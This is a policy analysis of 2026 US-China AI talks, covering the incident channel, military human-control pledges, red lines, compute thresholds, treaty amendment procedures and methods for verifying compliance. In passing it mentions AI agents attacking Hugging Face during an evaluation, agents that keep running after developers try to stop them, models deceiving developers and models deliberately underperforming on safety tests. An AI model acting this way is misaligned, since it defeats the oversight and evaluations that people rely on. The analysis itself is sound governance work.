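The 2026 talks between the United States and China produced several vague texts. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). This is the closest thing to a threshold in any public account of the talks. Bessent's proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for threats such as uncontrollable agents.

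Later that week, after the summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up the channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares it with the Chinese text, which is almost identical. The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more.

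| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" instead of "SI" (super intelligence) |
| Dialogue, September | An exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next one by November | The same, under the name "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| AI in general, 19 November | Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" | The two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control |
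| Military decisions, 19 November | Bessent said that AI should not act alone in major military actions | No mention |

The Chinese column for November follows Xinhua's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails and no date for negotiating them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

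The September texts do not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, and analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

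In mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention any change.

On 10 November Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would matter more for the cyber test than the channel. But Xinhua's report doesn't mention testing, and neither leader has announced an exchange.

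### Human involvement in military decisions

Speaking to CNBC on 20 November, Bessent worded the military understanding in three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

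These rules would permit different things. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule would forbid this automatic firing, while the other two probably would not. The third rule would also let a general launch an offensive and then leave every choice of target to software, which the first would forbid. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander must confirm each strike or need only approve the whole operation. The governments also do not define "involved", so the word could cover an officer who has four seconds to press a button.

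VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Xi may have agreed to it in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have presented Xi's general remark about human control as something more specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

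Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that one in writing. It concerns a single, rare act that both states already reserve for their leaders, so neither had to change its practice.

### What "incident" leaves open

The purpose of an incident channel is clear enough. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Neither government would have an obvious way to convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

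Existing laws define incidents mostly by the harm they cause. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, but also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer.

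It isn't clear that either definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody died and lawyers could dispute whether the damage to property was serious. These definitions are reasonable for a report that companies write afterwards, but they suit an alert badly because nobody knows in the first hours how much harm there will be.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they promised in 1971 to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Someone had to judge whether an incident could create such a risk. In 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the date, the launch area and the area of impact. A junior officer can apply the second rule without having to judge the risk of war, but the two countries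 took 17 more years to agree on it.

The World Health Organization found a way to make a judgement more uniform without listing every case. Its older regulations required countries to report a few named diseases, which was no help with new ones such as SARS in 2003. Since 2007, countries have had to report some diseases always, and for anything else an official answers four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
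2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are yes, the country must notify the organisation within 24 hours. "Serious" is still vague, but an official who is unsure about one answer can often use the others to decide whether to notify.

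### A clause for a duty officer

For the channel between Washington and Beijing, a clause built on facts that an officer can observe might read like this:

1. The duty officer alerts the other side within six hours of learning that an AI system has entered, changed or disabled a computer system without its owner's permission, if the officer's own government did not order it and either
   - the affected system is in the other country or belongs to its government, or
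   - the AI system is still running after its developer has tried for an hour to stop it.
2. The officer sends the alert if these facts are more likely than not. The officer does not need to know the cause.
3. The alert gives the time, the affected system, whether the activity is continuing, and a person to call. It leaves out the model's weights, the prompts and the method of attack.
4. The other side confirms receipt within an hour, and the sender provides an update every 24 hours until both sides close the case.
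5. An alert is not an admission of responsibility.

The time limits are guesses that the two governments would have to test in exercises. Of Wu's three examples, the clause covers the intrusion but not the stolen model or the market crash, which would each need their own observable facts. If an OpenAI model had got into a Chinese government website instead of an Australian one, Washington would have had to send an alert. In the Hugging Face case, American AI agents attacked an American company, so China would have been alerted only if OpenAI had tried and failed to stop them.

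The exception for actions that a government ordered is necessary because neither country would promise to report its own espionage, though it looks like a large loophole. With this exception, sending an alert implies that the government did not order the action, so a government could send a false alert to cover a real attack. The officer who sends it may even believe it, because an intelligence service is unlikely to tell the duty desk about a secret operation. The updates make such a lie harder to keep up, but they can't rule it out.

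The officer also has to learn of the incident first. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and that the White House Accord sets no deadline for doing so. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An American duty officer with six hours to send an alert might therefore wait two weeks for the information, or learn of the incident only from the press. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but Delo describes responsibility for AI as divided among several ministries and agencies, so it is unclear which of them would respond to a call. To work, the alert clause would need a second clause in which each government promises to make its developers report to the duty officer within, say, two hours.

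### One red line made testable

Prohibitions also need wording that can be applied and revised. In September 2025, Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is one of the few texts since then that resemble a red line.

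The organisers give several examples of possible red lines. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Most people would support this prohibition, but a tester could not apply it.

The main difficulty is the word "capable". Read literally, it covers an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and no finite test can rule that out. If an agent fails in all $n$ independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below

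$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that the agent's success rate is below 5%, the tester needs 59 failures in a row. If the agent succeeds once, the tester needs 93 attempts in total. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. At five hours per attempt, that is about 1,500 hours of running time, although many attempts can run at once.

A testable version of the red line could therefore look like this:

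- *Test.* A qualified tester lets the agent attack five simulated control networks, of the kind that run waterworks and power stations. The developer has not seen them. The tester switches off the agent's refusals and gives it no human help.
- *Measure.* The tester records the share of attempts in which the agent stops the simulated pumps or cuts the simulated power.
- *Threshold.* The agent crosses the red line unless the tester can show with 95% confidence, on each network, that it succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts.
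- *Uncontrolled release.* The developer publishes the weights, or gives access to customers whose identity it has not checked.

The 5% threshold is a political choice. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker who can try 14 times without getting caught has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Since simulated networks have no defenders, the test would also stop some agents that could not do much damage in reality.

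Exact wording can also make an obligation harder to agree on. The original sentence names no country's products, but adding the definition of uncontrolled release makes open-weight models suspect, and many of the best ones are Chinese. Chinese negotiators might sign the original and refuse the version with the definition. If they did, the two governments would at least know what they disagreed about.

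### Counting training computation

Lawmakers avoid these difficulties when they use a *compute threshold*, a quantity of training computation above which a rule applies. For most language models, the computation is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ but below the $10^{26}$ in the laws of California and New York. The same model therefore falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside the two American laws.

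A threshold like this is easy to write because it needs no test. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, and careful prompting doesn't change it. But a given amount of computation produces better models every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ a year, a model that needed $10^{25}$ operations will need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{g^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. The last column of the table shows how long it takes before a developer can match a $10^{26}$-operation model with only $10^{25}$ operations.

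| Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until $10^{25}$ does the work of $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 1.3 years |

Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required computation halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Their 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year, so a sixfold improvement is slightly outside it. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text. The computation required for hacking could fall faster or more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain appears only at large scale. If so, small developers catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

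A fixed threshold also goes out of date in the other direction, because developers use more compute for training every year. EU negotiators settled on $10^{25}$ floating-point operations in December 2023, when hardly any model exceeded that amount. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The rule thus came to cover more models that were no longer at the frontier, while increasingly capable models could stay below the threshold.

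Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise with spending, while one meant to cover every model that could do a certain kind of damage has to fall as efficiency improves. If the text states the threshold but not its purpose, the first attempt to revise it will reopen the argument about what it is for.

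Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support such thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude measure but recommend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The second position is more convincing, since a regulator cannot test every model and needs some way to choose where to start.

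The AI Act treats its threshold roughly this way. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. In California, a state department recommends updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

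### Thresholds for ability, and "before release"

A *capability threshold* imposes extra duties once a model reaches a measured level of ability. More efficient training doesn't make the threshold obsolete, because a model that can break into a power station is equally dangerous however little its training cost. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and the results vary with the tester and the prompts. Developers' own thresholds also tend to be loosely worded. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one sign of high cyber capability is that a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and two testers could easily disagree about what is reasonable.

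The cyber-testing proposal could use both kinds of threshold. Training computation would determine which models need a test, and the test result would determine what the developer has to do next.

The remaining problem is the phrase "before release". The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so the text needs an earlier starting point, for instance:

> A developer may not connect a covered model to the internet, or give anyone outside the company access to it, until a qualified tester has tested it in isolation as described in the annex.

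This would be more burdensome than it looks. Developers train agents partly by letting them use the web, so the first test would come during training, and the model could become much more capable afterwards. The annex would have to require another test after a certain amount of further training, which would reintroduce the compute threshold. Developers might well prefer to train agents on an imitation web, but that costs money to build and may produce worse agents.

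### Silence as consent at sea

All these numbers belong in an annex, and the states need a way to change it without negotiating a new treaty. Maritime law provides the best-known method. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules for lifeboats, fire protection, radio equipment and much else. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect because many governments never completed the paperwork, even though few had strong objections.

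The 1974 version reversed the default for the technical rules through *tacit acceptance*. A committee open to all members adopts an amendment by a two-thirds majority. Members then have two years to object, a period the same majority can shorten to one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of members object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the governments that objected. The convention's basic articles still require formal acceptance.

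In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. In April 1988 governments adopted a rule requiring indicators on the bridge to show whether such doors are closed. The rule took effect in October 1989, only 18 months later.

An AI agreement could copy this procedure with computing power in place of tonnage. It would help with slow or indifferent governments, which on AI is probably most of them. It would do little about a government that opposes an amendment, because objecting takes only a letter. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power, so it could block any amendment on its own. Even if the drafters left out the computing-power condition, it could still exempt itself. Small countries also risk becoming bound by a rule that none of their officials had time to read.

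### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a general ban with specific lists. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and has it only in types and amounts that suit that purpose. Three lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The ban doesn't depend on these lists, so a new poison is illegal as a weapon from the day somebody makes it, even if it takes years to be listed.

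This mattered in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent, which the schedules did not include. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals, and Russia then made its own proposal. The conference of all members adopted both by consensus in November 2019, after Russia had shortened its list. The changes, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020.

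Any member can propose a technical change. The director-general of the treaty's organisation evaluates the proposal, and an executive council of 41 states makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. Members can't opt out of an approved change, which binds them all after 180 days.

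METR's time horizon has doubled about every 4.4 months, which gives a comparison for the speed of these procedures. The times below start from the decision that opens the period for objections.

| Procedure | What stops a change | Time until it takes effect | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS | Objections from over a third of members, or from those with half the tonnage | At least 18 months | 17 times |
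| Chemical schedules, if nobody objects | One objection sends it to the conference | About 9 months | 4 times |
| EU compute threshold | An objection from the Parliament or the Council | 3 to 6 months | 1.6 to 2.6 times |

The Novichok changes took 20 months from the first proposal, long enough for a 23-fold increase at this pace. The EU's procedure is the quickest, but it depends on shared institutions, which the United States and China lack. Both countries belong to SOLAS and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they have already accepted that a technical annex can change without a new ratification. Like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure can bind a member that voted against a change, which the United States would find hard to accept for AI.

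For AI, the division between a general ban and a list is more useful than the voting rules. An agreement could bar states from letting developers release models that give substantial help with attacks on critical infrastructure, while an annex could set the tests and thresholds that trigger a duty to report. The ban would still cover a model with a new, unlisted ability. The annex could also follow the example of the entries for the two Novichok families, which describe a chemical structure with interchangeable parts and so cover thousands of compounds, many of which nobody has ever made. It could similarly list abilities instead of naming models.

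The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a quick procedure only for administrative or technical changes, and negotiators of an AI agreement would argue about which changes qualify. Replacing an outdated hacking task in a model evaluation is technical, but lowering the compute threshold makes more companies subject to the agreement, and their governments will call that change political.

The drafters could avoid some of that argument by agreeing on a default in advance. If the rule is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, the threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless the members vote to stop it. A government that wanted to keep the old number would then have to persuade the others. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.8 a year, the threshold after two years would be about a third of what it should be, and some developers would have to test models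 less capable than the rule was meant to cover.

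## Checking that other states comply

Even when an obligation is worded precisely, each government has to judge whether the others are keeping it. It can use inspectors, instruments or reports from people who know what is going on. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board says in a brief that outsiders should be able to confirm how a developer trained an AI system, what the system can do, and whether its safety tests were done properly.

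Two studies from July 2025 set out the options. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, describe more than 20 methods and the problems with each. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, ask which kinds of agreement states could check at all. (The studies share an author, Miles Brundage, so they are not fully independent.)

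Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet check compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited checks on AI in weapons. The understanding on military decisions that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would therefore be among the hardest agreements to check.

### What has to be checked

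Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims a government must confirm about another country. The table applies them to the cyber test and to a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

| Claim | Cyber test before release | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work happened as declared | The model in use is the one the testers saw | The training run used the declared amount of computation |
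| The declared work obeys the rule | A qualified tester ran the agreed test and reported the real score | That amount is below the limit |
| Known data centres did nothing else on a large scale | They ran no untested model | They hosted no second training run |
| There are no hidden data centres | No untested model runs elsewhere | No training run takes place elsewhere |

A state that wants to cheat will cheat on the claim that others check least reliably. If the chances of catching a false claim are 95%, 90%, 90% and 40%, the system catches a careful violator about 40% of the time, and improving the first three checks doesn't change that. Adding a second, independent check of the weakest claim that also catches 40% of violations would raise the chance to 64%.

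Compliance with the cyber test is easy to check when a company starts selling a new model, because anyone can notice the release and ask for the test report. But a government could use an untested model privately, for instance to attack other countries' networks, and outsiders would have no release to notice.

Confirming that a score reflects a model's full capability is even harder. A foreign inspector might establish that the right model was given the right test, but not that it performed as well as it could. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance among the open problems of evaluation, and monitoring equipment cannot solve it.

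### Why software is harder to check than missiles

A long-range missile is usually around 20 metres long and needs a silo, a submarine or a very large vehicle. Satellites can photograph many of these. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of checking missiles helped make that treaty possible.

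An AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. Satellite images can show a data centre's size and power lines, but not whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

Secrecy is a further difficulty. An inspector with full access to a model could take a copy of it, a risk that does not arise when inspectors count missiles.

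Both studies concentrate on chips because, unlike models, they are physical objects. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. If 10,000 chips each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second for 90 days, they perform

$$10^4 \times 4\times10^{14} \times 7.8\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{25}$$

operations in total, which is above the EU's compute threshold. Smaller jobs largely fall outside these proposals. That limits the intrusion into ordinary computing, but running a model takes much less computation than training it, and a few copies of a good hacking model might be enough to do serious damage.

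### Methods of checking

| Method | What it shows | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip accounting | Who has the chips and whether any are missing | Locations, owners and customers | Parts already in use for export controls |
| Inspection of data centres | What equipment is there and whether anyone has tampered with it | Layout and security arrangements | Possible now |
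| Features built into chips | Which code and data the chips processed | Few if the features are secure, almost everything if they are not | Early versions exist, but not secure enough against a state |
| Devices beside chips | Whether data traffic and power use fit the declared work | Traffic that could include the model | Designs and small prototypes |
| Re-running samples | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Model, training data and code | Research problems remain |
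| Staff reporting | Violations that employees know about | Whatever employees know | Could start quickly |

*Declarations and chip accounting.* Owners of large computing clusters would declare what they have and what they use it for. Inspectors would follow a random sample of chips from the factory to the data centre and on to destruction. Declaring locations is a smaller concession than it sounds, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Chips sold before the system began are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have to find out where they went.

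American export controls have become a way to test such checks. In July 2025, the Trump administration recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips but had not settled the method or the cost, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). In February 2026, the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced that it intended to develop a system to do this. An American official called it a voluntary pilot of cryptographic tracking and checks on end users, according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026). In November, the US government began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

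*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates live video tours, in which an auditor directs the camera through a data centre, as relatively established but relatively invasive. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer is equally invasive and still new. As the study suggests, methods tested on exports could later be used in international agreements. However, export controls let a seller check its buyers, and no American developer has had to open its data centres to a foreign government in return.

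Inspectors visit data centres with escorts, compare the equipment with the declaration, and examine seals and cameras for tampering. They can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, looking for about 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as feasible now, but labour-intensive and not continuous. An inspector also can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that they can admit inspectors later.

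Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but no independent evaluator has a continuing right to be inside a lab during training. The regulators' inspections inform the Chinese government, and Washington would have little reason to rely on them.

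Many chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a chip run a program on data that even the machine's owner can't read. Chips could use these features to sign a record of which code and data produced a model. A stricter version would control how chips are used as well as check it, by making them refuse to run anything without permission.

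Security is the main weakness. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in features of this kind, counting both its own and those of its competitor AMD. China would also have to trust American chips to report accurately on Chinese companies, or the United States would have to trust Chinese chips. If the existing chips proved too insecure, replacing them would cost $120 billion in Baker and colleagues' example of four million chips at $30,000 each.

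Separate devices placed beside chips avoid some of these problems because both sides can design them together, keep them simple and take apart a random sample. Some devices copy part of the data that travels between chips, while others measure electricity use or heat. Analysts then check whether the copied data or measurements fit the work the owner declared.

They also check whether all the computation is accounted for. If the cluster described above could perform $3\times10^{25}$ operations and the measurement has a 10% margin of error, about $3\times10^{24}$ operations could go unexplained. That gap is acceptable for a limit of $10^{25}$ operations but too large for some treaty proposals, whose limits start at $10^{21}$ or $10^{23}$.

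The two studies differ on how soon such devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think states might design and install some of them within several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expect that precise accounting could require millions of devices, and that the most thorough network monitors would need changes to proprietary hardware.

So far the evidence favours the slower estimate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a network device, and the design does not deal with undeclared chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed with 16 AI chips. The company calls this "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says that nobody has worked out how to scale up from two servers to 100,000 chips. The field is growing, however. In May 2026 a workshop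 on ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Inspectors can check a developer's account of a training run by re-running samples of it. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and records the data it used. It also deposits a *cryptographic commitment* to each record, which is a short string that doesn't reveal the record. If the developer changes the record later, the string no longer matches. Inspectors pick segments of the run at random and repeat them on computers they trust. If the records for 5% of the segments were false, checking 100 segments would catch at least one false record more than 99% of the time. For a run with 10,000 segments, that takes about 1% of the original computation.

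Repeated calculations don't always match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small deviations, and researchers still need better ways to detect records fabricated to fall within them. Re-running a sample also can't reveal work that the developer never declared, so inspectors have to combine it with the accounting described above. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a system that would do both and could distinguish training from ordinary use.

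*Staff reporting.* Inspectors would meet employees regularly and in private, show them parts of what their employer had declared, and ask whether it was true. Narrow questions protect other secrets, while anonymity and rewards encourage people to speak. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% if only 20 people knew.

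The chances that individual employees will report a violation are not really independent, since a government that frightens one employee usually frightens the rest. After the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s, it employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Baker and colleagues think that staff reporting could in principle verify an agreement on its own. The Soviet case supports Harack and colleagues, who want to use staff reporting in addition to other checks. Such reporting will also become less useful as AI takes over more of the developers' work and fewer people know what is happening.

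### Checking the cyber test

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which rival states would build and guard together. For the cyber test, it could work like this:

1. The developer deposits a cryptographic commitment to its model, then sends the encrypted model to the neutral data centre.
2. The foreign tester sends its secret hacking tasks there, also encrypted.
3. The computers run the test. Neither side sees the other's material, and only the score leaves the building.
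4. Devices in the developer's own data centres record commitments to the models they run, and inspectors later check a sample against the model that took the test.

Britain's AISI has tried something similar on a small scale, running confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The partners in that pilot already trusted each other, and Baker and colleagues suspect that a determined attacker could defeat the current technology.

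Even a small update gives the model a new commitment, and developers update their models often. The agreement would have to say which updates require another test, because retesting after every update would keep the neutral data centre constantly occupied. It would also have to let humans examine unusual results, because they can't detect a broken test from the score alone, such as the one caused by a misnamed file in the Network's agent exercise.

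### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building compliance into AI systems. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, if the treaty prohibited attacks on power grids, the agent would refuse an order to attack one. Governments might then accept less monitoring of their daily operations, since the agents would enforce the treaty on their own users.

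The other side would still have to confirm that a government used only such agents, which requires the same checks on models and hidden computers as before. The agents would also have to interpret treaties reliably, even though lawyers often disagree about what treaties mean. The proposal mainly concerns agents that states deploy, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company, and nobody is known to have ordered the attack. Because the proposal relies on agents behaving as designed, it does least to prevent incidents caused by agents that malfunction.

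### One violator among a thousand sites

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules. Their system detects 90% of violations and wrongly raises an alarm at 1% of honest sites. On average there are

$$0.9 + 999 \times 0.01 \approx 10.9$$

alarms, of which 0.9 are real. An alarm therefore means about an 8% chance of a violation. The system is 90% reliable in one sense, but a government that treated every alarm as proof would wrongly accuse ten sites for each violator it caught. If the check took place every three months, there would be about 40 false alarms a year.

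A follow-up inspection has to find the violator among the roughly eleven sites that failed the first check. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent, a site that fails both has about an 89% chance of being in violation. However, only 81% of violators would fail both checks. If the mistakes have the same cause, such as a fault in the analysis software, the second check adds almost nothing. The follow-up should therefore use different evidence. After an alarm from a power meter, for instance, inspectors could re-run samples of the declared work or interview staff.

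*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch in the data does not show whether somebody cheated or a component failed. Cheating becomes safer if states excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement collapses if they treat every malfunction as cheating. The two sides need to run the system for some time before its results count, to learn what its typical false alarms look like.

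Baker and colleagues suggest increasing the pressure in stages. The inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, then demand more intrusive checks. Only then would they ask for a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. If the first two stages follow every alarm automatically, a visit doesn't amount to an accusation, which matters because most of the sites visited have broken no rules.

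Follow-up also has to be quick, because a model could be obsolete before a slow investigation established what it was. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China. American agents and the Singapore police made on-site checks, but the case was still unresolved in November 2026.

### How scientists learned to detect nuclear tests

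Nuclear test negotiators faced the same problem, because earthquakes can look like underground explosions. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight Eastern and Western countries met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could monitor a test ban. Each year, 20 to 100 earthquakes as strong as an explosion of at least five kilotons would remain unidentified, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

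The experts had data from only one fully underground test, a small American explosion in 1957. In October 1958 the United States conducted more, and their signals were weaker than expected. Many more earthquakes would therefore resemble a five-kiloton explosion, and American officials concluded that the proposed network would work well only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. The new data were a genuine scientific correction, but they reached the Soviet negotiators in January 1959, after treaty talks had begun, and the Soviet side saw them as an attempt to go back on an agreed result.

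The governments then argued about how many inspections to allow. By early 1963, the United States had reduced its demand from about 20 a year to seven, partly because research had shown that fewer Soviet earthquakes would look suspicious. Khrushchev offered two or three. In the example of the eleven alarms, three inspections would reach the violator about 25% of the time and seven about 57%. In the units of the earlier payoff tables, the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 4 with three inspections but only 1.75 with seven.

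Scientists could supply such percentages but could not determine how much risk a government should accept. The Soviet leadership regarded inspections as cover for espionage, while American senators wanted more of them. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside the testing country, but left underground tests legal.

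In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, following a Swedish proposal, set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Its mandate excluded the political question of whether such a network would be good enough to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The group kept working after negotiations on a full ban broke down in 1980, and ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995.

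A separate dispute concerned the size of explosions. In 1974 the two superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate the yield $Y$ from the magnitude $m$ of the seismic signal with a formula such as

$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y,$$

where $a$ depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada, which raised the magnitude by about 0.35. With $b = 0.8$, an analyst who used the Nevada value of $a$ would overestimate a Soviet explosion by a factor of $10^{0.35/0.8} \approx 2.7$. A permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410.

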